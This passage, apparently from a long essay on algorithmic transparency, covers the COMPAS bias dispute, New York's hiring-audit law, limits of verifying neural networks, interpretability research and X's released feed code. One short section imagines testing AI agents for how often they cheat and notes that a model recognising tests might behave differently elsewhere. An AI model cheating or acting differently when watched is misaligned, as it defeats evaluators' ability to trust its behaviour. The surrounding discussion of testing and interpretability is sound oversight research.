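The best-known study of this kind examined COMPAS, the risk score that the Wisconsin defendant objected to. Its vendor, Northpointe, kept the calculation secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed with COMPAS in 2013 and 2014. Its reporters could not test the program on invented defendants, so they compared the scores of real defendants with what those defendants did afterwards.

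ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. The reporters kept the 11,757 people whom the county had scored before trial, and matched them by name and date of birth to public records of later arrests. They checked 400 of the matches and found errors in just under 4%. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted anything above 4 as a prediction of higher risk. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out minor matters such as traffic tickets. For the defendants with two years of records, the results were:

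| | Not arrested again, low score | Not arrested again, higher score | Arrested again, low score | Arrested again, higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 990 | 805 | 532 | 1,369 |
| White defendants | 1,139 | 349 | 461 | 505 |

Among Black defendants who were not arrested again, 805 of 1,795 had a higher score, a false positive rate of 45%. The rate for white defendants was 23%. Among defendants who were arrested again, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score, which is the opposite error. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

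Northpointe replied with a different calculation from the same data. Among defendants with higher scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again, so a higher score meant roughly the same risk of rearrest for both groups. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), also defended COMPAS and accused ProPublica of faulty statistics.

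### Why the two measures conflict

Both sides' percentages were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that a risk score which satisfies Northpointe's measure will generally fail ProPublica's if one group has a higher rate of reoffending. The proof needs only one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a higher score who reoffend.

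The equation comes from counting the people the score flags. The score correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the whole group, and for each person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly. Multiplying the two gives the share of the group that it flags wrongly. Dividing that by 1 − p, the share that does not reoffend, gives the false positive rate. So if two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different p, their false positive rates must also differ.

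Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend, and 25 of 100 in another. In both groups, a score flags 60% of the reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. In the first group it flags 50 people, 30 of them correctly, so it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 who do not reoffend, or 40%. In the second group it flags 25 people, 15 of them correctly, so it wrongly flags 10 of the 75 who do not reoffend, or 13%. To raise the second rate to 40% while still flagging 60% of the reoffenders, the score would have to wrongly flag 30 of those 75, and then only a third of the people it flagged in that group would reoffend.

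In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again. Some critics of ProPublica had suggested raising the cut-off from 4 to 7, but Chouldechova found that the imbalance in error rates remained when she did so.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result about three conditions for scores that are probabilities. Among people given a 70% risk, about 70% in each group should reoffend. The average score of people who reoffend should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people who do not. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. Even meeting them approximately requires being close to one of those two situations. The result holds for any method of scoring, so a judge who estimated risks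 by hand would face the same conflict.

An auditor therefore has to decide which errors matter most before passing or failing a system. The choice depends partly on what happens to the people the system flags. If a higher score keeps someone in jail, ProPublica's measure is a strong choice because it shows how often that happens to people who would not have been arrested again. If a judge is using the score to compare two defendants, a 7 should mean the same risk for both.

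An auditor can calculate every quantity in Chouldechova's equation from scores and outcomes, without knowing how COMPAS works. Walmsley therefore seems to go too far in claiming that nobody can judge the balance between fairness and accuracy without knowing how much a characteristic such as race contributes to a decision. The outcomes are a more serious problem, because arrests depend on where the police look as well as on who commits crimes. Unequal policing could explain part of the difference in base rates, and an auditor who treats arrests as an accurate record of crime would not detect it.

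### The dispute over age

ProPublica also used a regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors. It reported that, after adjusting for age, sex, earlier crimes and later arrests, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. This suggested that COMPAS scores depended on race, or on something closely connected with it.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, disputed this by trying to reconstruct part of the secret calculation. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gave an equation that multiplied age by a fixed weight, so each extra year should lower the raw score by the same amount. The researchers plotted raw scores against age and looked at the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with no criminal history or other risk factors. If the guide was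 right, those lowest points would form a straight line, but they formed a curve. The researchers estimated that the score fell by 0.056 a year up to the age of 33, 0.033 a year until about 50, and 0.021 a year after that.

ProPublica's regression divided defendants into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), so it treated a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age, although COMPAS did not. The median age was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants, so the regression may have attributed to race a difference that was due to age.

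To test this, Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimate of the age effect from each score and trained several kinds of model to predict the remainder, with and without the defendant's race. Including race barely improved the predictions, with one type of model's typical error falling from 0.533 to 0.524. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

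They also tried a rule that predicts an arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and for no one else. Its false positive rate was about 10 points higher for Black defendants, and its false negative rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants. The gap was smaller than COMPAS's, but the rule used only age. A score that did penalise race could produce the same kind of gap, so error rates alone cannot show whether a score penalises race.

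The reanalysis has the same limitation as the study it criticises. The researchers had none of the answers to COMPAS's questions about work, education and drug use, and they could not explain most of what remained of the score after they removed age. They acknowledge that they cannot verify their reconstruction. Northpointe replied that its guide was an informal description rather than a technical document. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), the researchers pointed out that this description was an equation, and took the reply as a sign that they had been right about age.

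Rudin and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that ProPublica's error rates matter less because ProPublica itself thought it necessary to control for age and criminal history. If a judge detains a man because of his score, and he would not have been arrested again, he is harmed even if the score was responding to his age. The reanalysis weakens ProPublica's claim about how COMPAS works much more than its claim about which people COMPAS misclassifies.

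Others could check ProPublica's work because it had published its data and code. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, used the same files to show that ProPublica had made an important error when it constructed its data on reoffending within two years.

A tester who can submit invented cases can learn more than ProPublica could. She could run the same defendant through COMPAS at 24, 25 and 26 and see the effect of age directly. But she would still have to decide which explanations her cases should distinguish. If every seasonal worker she tests has a gap in employment, a network that penalises gaps and a network that penalises seasonal work will give the same results.

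### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City has made input-output testing a legal duty. Its Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It covers software that uses machine learning to score or rank candidates for a job or promotion. As DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, sets out, an employer that uses such a tool has to:

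- hire an independent auditor every year to compare selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity, and report their ratios
- post a summary of the latest audit on its website
- tell candidates in the city that it uses the tool

The audit is essentially the ratio calculation from the lender example. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied, although it may face a claim under other discrimination laws. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules also let auditors, or whoever sets their standards, decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

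For *Null Compliance*, 155 students posing as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if the software's output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules other conclusions. An employer that says it gives the score no more weight than an interview can decide that it is exempt, even if a competitor with identical software has to publish an audit. Some employers may not use such tools, and others may have emailed their notices, but an outsider cannot tell these cases apart.

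Nearly all the audits that the students did find reported ratios above 0.8. Most hiring software may treat groups fairly equally, but employers with worse results also had a good reason not to publish them. The maximum penalty for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. The 116 audits, in 44 reports, covered only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies.

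The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints, but applicants who do not know that software screened them cannot complain about it. DLA Piper reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective". According to the vendor's post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, the department had received two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, where the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17. In a statement reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller said the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

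New York City has promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

Local Law 144 is weak evidence against input-output testing itself, because most employers apparently never published a test. It is better evidence that testing depends on some disclosure. A tester first has to know that a system exists and who uses it, and the law let employers decide whether to reveal even that.

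### Testing language models for cheating

Testers can use the same approach on large language models, whose outputs are text and actions instead of scores. Suppose a tester wants to know how often three AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) cheat. She writes 25 scenarios in which cheating is possible and puts each agent through each scenario 10 times, for 250 runs per agent. The first agent cheats in 2 runs (0.8%), the second in 10 (4%) and the third in 150 (60%).

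A company choosing an agent could use these numbers without understanding the models' weights. The small difference between the first two agents is less reliable than the large gap between them and the third. All 10 of the second agent's cheating runs could have come from a single scenario, so a different set of scenarios might have reversed the first two agents' ranking. But the third agent's 150 cheating runs must have come from at least 15 of the 25 scenarios. The rates do not show why it cheats so much more than the others. They also cover only these scenarios, and a model that recognised them as tests might behave differently elsewhere.

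### What testing leaves unanswered

Input-output testing works well for detecting harm and comparing how a system treats different groups, which are two of the main purposes of transparency. It is less useful to a person who wants the reasons for one decision. If a loan applicant could rerun her application through the lender's network with small changes, she could find a counterfactual explanation, meaning a change that would have altered the decision, but not a justification for why that detail should count. Most people cannot run such tests. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner whose case Rudin and colleagues describe, was denied parole after somebody entered an error on his COMPAS form. He found the error but couldn't show that it had changed his score, because the calculation was secret and he couldn't rerun it with the right answer.

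Testing outputs also reveals little about what the designers intended. Sweeney's searches showed that names associated with Black people brought up more advertisements about arrests, but not whether an advertiser had chosen those names or software had learned the pattern from people's clicks. To find out, someone would have to ask the people responsible or read the kind of records Kroll wants developers to keep.

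Testing also cannot guarantee how a system will behave on inputs that nobody tried. Suppose the regulator runs 300 randomly chosen applications through the network and finds no serious errors. The true error rate could still be as high as 1%, since a system with that rate would get through 300 random cases without an error about 5% of the time. If the lender handles 100,000 applications a year, a 1% rate would mean serious errors for 1,000 people. An examiner with internal access might find such errors in other ways, but one who has only outputs needs more tests, and the tests have to resemble the applications the lender receives, which can change. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a study of a New Mexico jail that uses the score, argues that risk tools need continual revalidation because institutions and the people in them change over time.

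## Can people understand a complex model by examining its internals?

A network's weights determine how it responds to every input, including inputs no tester has tried. But an examiner who has the weights may still be unable to learn anything useful from them. Some people argue, based on a theorem about computer programs, that she must fail whatever tools she uses. More often, people argue that the work would take too long or that no human could follow the result.

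### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that if some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has that property. This result, known as Rice's theorem, applies to properties such as "refuses at least one seasonal worker", but not to "contains the word *seasonal*", which is a property of the program's text.

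The proof relies on an earlier result of Alan Turing's, that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose somebody had a perfect checker for refusals of seasonal workers. She could use it to do what Turing showed to be impossible:

1. She takes any program P and asks whether it stops.
2. She writes a new program that runs P, ignores the result, and then refuses every seasonal worker who applies.
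3. If P stops, the new program goes on to refuse seasonal workers. If P runs for ever, the new program never gets that far and refuses nobody.
4. She gives the new program to the checker, and its answer tells her whether P stops.

So the perfect checker cannot exist, and a similar construction works for any other property of behaviour.

This rules out a single procedure that is right about all programs, but it does not stop anyone from analysing a particular program, as the lender's applicant does when she reads the formula and sees that arrears always count against her. An imperfect checker can also be useful. It might flag every program that refuses seasonal workers, along with some that don't, and a regulator could then clear the unflagged programs and examine the rest by hand.

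The theorem hardly applies to the lender's network anyway. The proof needs programs that might run for ever, whereas the network does a fixed number of multiplications for each application and then stops. The application form also allows only a finite number of different entries. A procedure that settles any question about the network's outputs therefore exists: run it on every possible application. The same is true of a language model each time it computes the next word, since it can take in only a limited amount of text. (An AI agent that writes and runs its own programs is harder to pin down, because those programs could be of any kind.)

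Rice's theorem also concerns a program's behavior, while the impossibility objection concerns the reasons for that behavior. Someone with a complete list of the network's answers could predict every refusal without knowing what the network was responding to. If the theorem limits anyone, it limits people who test programs as much as people who read their code.

### The cost of checking every case

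A computer can run the network on every possible application only if the form is short. Thirty yes-or-no questions allow 2³⁰ applications, or about 1.07 billion, and a computer that runs the network a million times a second would finish in about 18 minutes. But the lender's network takes in hundreds of details. Three hundred yes-or-no questions allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ applications, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe and too many for any computer to run.

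A model with many inputs can still be easy to check. If the lender used a formula that gave separate points for each of 300 answers, an examiner could find the lowest possible score by choosing the worse answer to each question, which takes 300 comparisons. This works because no answer changes the effect of another, which isn't true in a network.

Many networks consist largely of units that output a weighted sum of their inputs if the sum is positive and zero if it is not. Engineers call them ReLUs. Suppose the lender adds one such unit to its written formula:

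score = 2 × income − 3 × arrears + 4 × max(0, arrears − 6)

A regulator wants to confirm that an extra month of arrears never helps an applicant. Up to 6 months, the unit outputs zero and each month lowers the score by 3 points, as before. Beyond 6 months, the unit adds 4 points a month, so each extra month raises the score by 1. With an income of 33, an applicant who is 6 months behind scores 48 and is refused a loan, while one who is 8 months behind scores 50 and gets one. The regulator could find this fault by checking only two cases, one with the unit off and one with it on, because the score is a simple sum within each case.

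Each additional unit can double the number of cases, so thirty units can produce a billion. Researchers have proved that the difficulty isn't limited to one method. They study reachability, the problem of determining whether any permitted input leads a network to a specified output, such as whether anyone with no arrears and an income above 40 could score less than 50. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that this problem is NP-hard even for networks with one layer, so a method guaranteed to solve it quickly would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends this result to networks with one hidden layer and a single output, such as a credit score.

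The on-off units make the question hard. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains that if every unit simply passes on its weighted sum, the question reduces to linear programming, which computers solve efficiently. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) found flaws in earlier proofs of the hardness result, but no reason to doubt the result itself.

These results apply to the hardest networks of a given size, and a particular network may be much easier to analyze. Guy Katz and colleagues, who proved one of the earlier hardness results, also wrote a program that verified safety properties of experimental collision-avoidance networks for aircraft. Each network had 300 on-off units, which in theory allow 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, but the program could rule out most of them without checking each one.

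Verification also requires somebody to state the property mathematically. This is easy for "an extra month of arrears never helps an applicant", but for "the network treats seasonal workers fairly" somebody must first choose among conflicting measures of fairness. Nobody has a formula for whether a language model's answer is honest. A regulator who proves that extra arrears never help learns something valuable about the network, but not why it refused anybody.

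### Whether the complexity is needed

The lender might not need a network this hard to examine. Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2019 that organisations should not use black boxes for high-stakes decisions if a model people can read would predict as well, and that such a model often exists.

COMPAS is the best-known example. From the Broward County records that ProPublica had published, a program by Rudin and others produced this list of rules for predicting an arrest within two years:

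1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list is about as accurate as COMPAS with its 137 questions. COMPAS was not very accurate itself. By ProPublica's counts, its division into low and higher scores was right for about 65% of Black and white defendants. But courts were using it, and its complexity apparently made it no more accurate than the list.

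A defendant can apply the four rules to himself in seconds. He can also see that being 19 and male counts against him, and argue that a court should not consider either. Anyone can see how the rules treat age without a statistical reconstruction, though this does not necessarily make them fairer than COMPAS.

Rudin explains such results by arguing that many different models often predict about equally well, partly because the records omit much of what decides the outcome. When there are many good models, at least one is likely to be simple. Finding it can take more computing and skill than training a black box, since a program may have to search an enormous number of possible rule lists. A vendor that sells secret scores also has little reason to look for a model that its customers could easily copy.

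Some evidence also comes from lending. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO and several partners held a contest in which teams were supposed to build a black box that predicted loan repayment and then explain it. Rudin's team found that a readable model predicted repayment about as well as a black box, and submitted the readable model instead.

The argument is strongest for tables in which each entry has a clear meaning, such as income or the number of earlier arrests, and much weaker for images, sound and text. In a picture, the useful patterns are combinations of thousands of pixels that a network builds up layer by layer. Readable models are sometimes possible even for such complex data. Rudin has helped design image networks that show similar parts of training pictures as the reason for a classification. But nobody has a short list of rules that can translate a contract or write a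 program, so people who want to understand a large language model have to study the network itself.

### Tracing the steps of a language model

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. A common explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is spread over many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts. Researchers who hold this view try to separate the concepts before tracing how the model uses them.

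Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how they did this at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models:

1. They train a second network to reproduce the work of the original model's neurons with a much larger set of units called features. Only about a hundred features are active at each word, so each can be more specialised than a neuron.
2. They look at the passages of text in which a feature is active and give it a label, such as "Texas".
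3. For one particular prompt, they calculate how much each active feature adds to later features and to the answer. The result is a graph that can have millions of connections even when the prompt is short.
4. They remove the parts that matter least. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explained.
5. They go back to the original model, suppress or replace some of the features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

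*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. Asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, consistent with a memorised link between the two cities. It also contained a two-step path, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

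Greif doubts that the elements of a computation represent anything until people interpret them, and people did supply the label "Texas" here. But the label is more than a convenient way of talking about the graph, because it led to a prediction about what changing those features would do, and that prediction could have failed.

The method also leaves out much of the model's computation. In tests on a smaller research model, the substitute network chose the same next word as the original only half the time. The researchers correct for such differences on each prompt they study, but the corrections are numbers with no interpretation. The method does not explain the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information from one word to another, so a graph can show that information moved without showing why.

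Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then showed only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that a person needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of only tens of words. If a regulator wanted to trace 1,000 decisions by a language model that assessed loan applications, at three hours each, one researcher would need 3,000 hours, or nearly two working years. At the same success rate, the researcher would get satisfying explanations for about 250 decisions. Real applications would probably also be longer than these prompts.

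### Training a model to be readable

A developer can try to train a model whose internals are easier to understand, rather than interpret a finished one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

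The researchers trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while it still performed well, and called what remained a circuit. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit that does this has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. An attention component then uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. A reader can follow every step, as with the lender's formula.

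Studying a second circuit led the researchers to a fault on inputs they might never have thought to test. The model decided how many brackets should close a list by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. The researchers reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake. When they tried long lists, the model failed, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

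These achievements are very small compared with what language models can do. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. They have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Sparse models are also so inefficient to train and run that they will probably never match the best ordinary ones. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of even these small models remain uninterpreted.

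A readable circuit may also misrepresent the model. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication on simple English sentences, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but found that removing parts of a model can create a mechanism that the full model did not use. In one experiment, the model had to choose "him" or "her" in a sentence about two people. Circuits were extracted using only sentences in which one person was male and the other female. A circuit can get those sentences right by using the wrong person's gender and choosing the opposite pronoun. Many of the extracted circuits seem to have done so, because they failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, while the full model got 81% of those sentences right.

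The same procedure even found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, in which the model had to answer "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The replication's method may be part of the problem, because it set removed parts to zero, whereas OpenAI froze them at their average value. But OpenAI's approach gave circuits of about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name, which is a lot to read for such a simple task. The criticism concerns how researchers extract circuits and leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea. A follow-up, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, uses a language model to help explain individual weights across all the training data, so it doesn't depend on one narrow task.

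### Faster methods in 2026

The strongest new results from 2026 come from identifying the concepts a model is using at a given moment, rather than tracing every step. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) presents a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens identifies a pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. The researchers find these patterns by averaging the effects of small changes in activity over a thousand prompts. An examiner can then apply the lens to a new prompt and read a ranked list of words at each stage of the computation.

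Anthropic gave Claude a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the list partway through the model's processing, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. In another experiment, they replaced "France" with "China", and the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency all changed to match. This suggests that several parts of the model use the same representation, so an examiner who finds it can identify something that affects many answers.

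The lens reads patterns that make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed these patterns, Claude could still write fluently and answer multiple-choice questions, but it lost almost all its ability to reason in several steps. So the lens misses most of the model's processing, although it captures some of the most interesting parts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the full paper, adds that the basic lens handles only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and that its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report an improved version that finds intermediate steps more reliably.

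A list of words does not by itself explain a decision. If "arrears" appeared on the list while a language model assessed an application, the examiner would know that the concept was active, but not whether it counted against the applicant or how much. To find out, she would have to alter the concept inside the model and see how the decision changed.

*Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) challenges the assumption that bigger models must be harder to understand. It compares two standard designs for attention, a mechanism that models divide among many components called heads. On three tasks, models in which groups of heads share some parts relied on one or two heads, while models with fully separate heads used tens or hundreds. If this holds for other tasks, developers could make a model easier to trace by choosing the shared design.

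*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that many neurons that seem to do unrelated jobs started with one job and expanded from it. For example, a neuron that first detected the letter pair "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain that pair. Cammarata helped introduce the idea of superposition and now thinks researchers misread the evidence for it. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative direction) have one main job and that 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found fewer than 2% of neurons interpretable in an earlier model.

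Cammarata admits that the new figure depends heavily on what counts as one job, and calls the essay a working hypothesis. Even if the hypothesis is right, an examiner who knew what every neuron responds to would still have to work out how thousands of them combined to produce one decision. But she could start from the model itself instead of an imperfect substitute, and AI agents could run many of the experiments for her.

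Two of the leading research teams no longer treat complete explanations as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure practical progress. Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). It once aimed mainly to understand models' mechanisms fully, but now prioritizes work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that developers need to find out why models have misbehaved in real incidents. Another is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading what the models write.

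Neither announcement shows that full understanding is impossible, and Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. But regulators should not expect a complete account of a large model soon from the teams best placed to provide one.

### Written rules, small models and large networks

With a program like BOSCO, a programmer and a lawyer working together can establish which rule produced a decision and whether that rule matches the law. This takes more time the longer the program is and the more its parts affect one another. They may still overlook an error, as the readers of OpenSSL did.

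A learned rule list or short formula is just as easy to read, although nobody chose its numbers. To find out why a month of arrears costs 3 points instead of 2, the examiner would need the training data and the objective function. For a network with a few hundred units, she may also be able to prove that it has a particular property, if she can state the property precisely.

The lender's network, with its 5 million weights, is harder to understand, and she cannot count on a complete explanation of any one refusal. But the weights let her calculate how a small change in any input would move a given applicant's score, so she can search for bad decisions much more efficiently than someone who has only the outputs. She can also train a readable model on the same loan records. If that model predicts repayment as well as the network, the lender can no longer say that it needs the complexity. If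 it predicts slightly worse, the lender will have to argue that the network's extra accuracy justifies the loss of reasons.

Someone examining a large language model's internals can identify some of the active concepts, alter them to see whether the answer changes, and sometimes trace the main steps for a short prompt. They would need the weights, specialised skills and, for circuit tracing, a substitute network that is expensive to train. If they found that a model assessing loans was using applicants' nationality, and that changing this feature changed the decisions, they would have strong evidence against the lender. They would learn much less from finding no such feature. Lindsey and colleagues thought their method would very likely miss computations that matter for safety, and that a search that found no problem should only slightly reduce suspicion that a model is dangerous.

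## Does disclosure still inform when a system keeps changing?

An examiner who studies a lender's network learns about one set of weights, which the lender may have replaced by the time she finishes. Ananny and Crawford called disclosed code and data a snapshot for this reason. How much this matters depends on what has changed, because a disclosed copy remains accurate about a past decision after some changes but not others.

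### Five ways a system can change

Retraining produces new weights. Suppose the lender's formula was learned from past loans, and retraining lowers the penalty for a month of arrears from 3 points to 1.5. On Monday, before the retraining, the lender refused an applicant with an income of 28 and 4 months of arrears because she scored 44. Monday's copy of the formula still describes that refusal exactly, but under the new formula she scores 56 − 6 = 50, so a watchdog who had only the new copy would wrongly conclude that the lender had broken its own rule.

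A manual update has the same effect, except that a person chose the new number and a forum can ask why. It is also easier to miss, because the lender may keep its cut-off in a separate settings file that staff can change without touching the program. If they lower it from 50 to 44, the same applicant gets her loan even though the published code has not changed.

In an experiment, several versions run at once. The lender might give half its applicants a cut-off of 50 and the other half a cut-off of 40, to see how many more defaults the lower one causes. Two people who both score 44 could apply on the same afternoon and get different answers. A copy with both cut-offs would be accurate and up to date, but neither applicant could tell from it which cut-off the lender had used for her.

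A shift in the incoming data doesn't change the system, so a disclosed copy still describes every decision correctly, but the evidence about how well the system works goes out of date. If 4% of approved borrowers default in a good year and 9% in a recession, the error rate the lender published with its model becomes wrong even though the weights haven't changed.

Finally, some outputs vary with context or chance. A language model usually picks each word at random, using probabilities it calculates from its instructions and everything earlier in the conversation. If a model would refuse a certain loan application in 30 runs out of 100, repeatedly running a disclosed copy can show those odds, but it cannot establish which answer the applicant received last week.

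### The Twitter code of 2023

Twitter, now called X, published much of the code for its "For You" feed on 31 March 2023. The feed ranks posts from accounts a user follows alongside posts from accounts they don't follow. Elon Musk, who had bought the company a few months earlier, promised regular updates so that anybody could see how the feed ranked posts (Hutchinson, 2026, *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*).

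The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained why the code revealed so little in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. Twitter had left out the trained models and the data, which it could not release without violating users' privacy, so nobody could run the system to find out why it had recommended a particular post. It also withheld the code for training the models that detect most kinds of rule violation.

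Narayanan thought the most important thing Twitter disclosed was its ranking formula. Models predict how likely a user is to like a post, reply to it and so on, and the formula multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Twitter adjusts the weights too often to keep them in the code, so it had to publish them in a separate file, which it had already updated once by the time Narayanan wrote.

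In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing called the release highly redacted but saw no sign that the published parts were inauthentic. Messing also reported that a reply counted 27 times as much as a like.

The regular updates did not follow. The repository's history contains a version from July 2023 and a 2025 update that added 65,319 lines at once, so Hutchinson is slightly too harsh in writing that Twitter never updated the code.

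### An audit of the 2025 version

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined that 2025 version, which has about 615,000 lines. They worked backwards from the finished feed, tracing each decision to the code and data behind it until they either found its origin in the release or reached something outside it. They found 13 places where working code depended on something X had not published, such as a model, a list of labels or a setting.

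Many of these gaps exist because the system is built to change. The code gives each setting a default value, but X sets the live value while the system is running and can give different values to different experiment groups. All 30 ranking weights default to zero, so with the published values every post would get the same score. An auditor can see which kinds of engagement X predicts, but not which ones raise a post's score.

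Old code caused a different problem. X rebuilt the feed in 2025 but left three obsolete versions of the process in the repository. Bekavac and Mayer counted 36 settings that only this obsolete code referred to. An auditor who did not check whether the code was still in use could have reported on mechanisms that X had switched off.

Having several versions of the code also let outsiders see that X had replaced an explicit advantage for paying subscribers with one they cannot measure. The 2023 code multiplied the score of a paying subscriber's post by 4 for the author's followers and by 2 for other people. In the 2025 version, these boosts had been removed or remained only in code that no longer ran, but the ranking model still received each author's subscription status as an input.

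### Updates every four weeks

On 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish a new version of X's algorithm within a week, including the code that recommends advertisements, and to repeat this every four weeks with notes on the changes. X published the code on 20 January. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) found no ranking weights, trained model, training data or advertising code in it. X described the code only as "representative" of what it ran.

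The new system also replaced most hand-written rules with a trained model based on Grok, the language model made by Musk's company xAI. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the media researcher Gregor Wiedemann judged the release less transparent than earlier ones because any preference for certain kinds of post would now be inside the model rather than in code people could read.

Outside researchers could do little with the code X released. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) quotes the researcher Ruggero Lazzaroni: "We have the code to run the algorithm, but we don't have the model." X users still posted long threads of advice on how to go viral. The computer scientist John Thickstun said they could not possibly have drawn those conclusions from the release.

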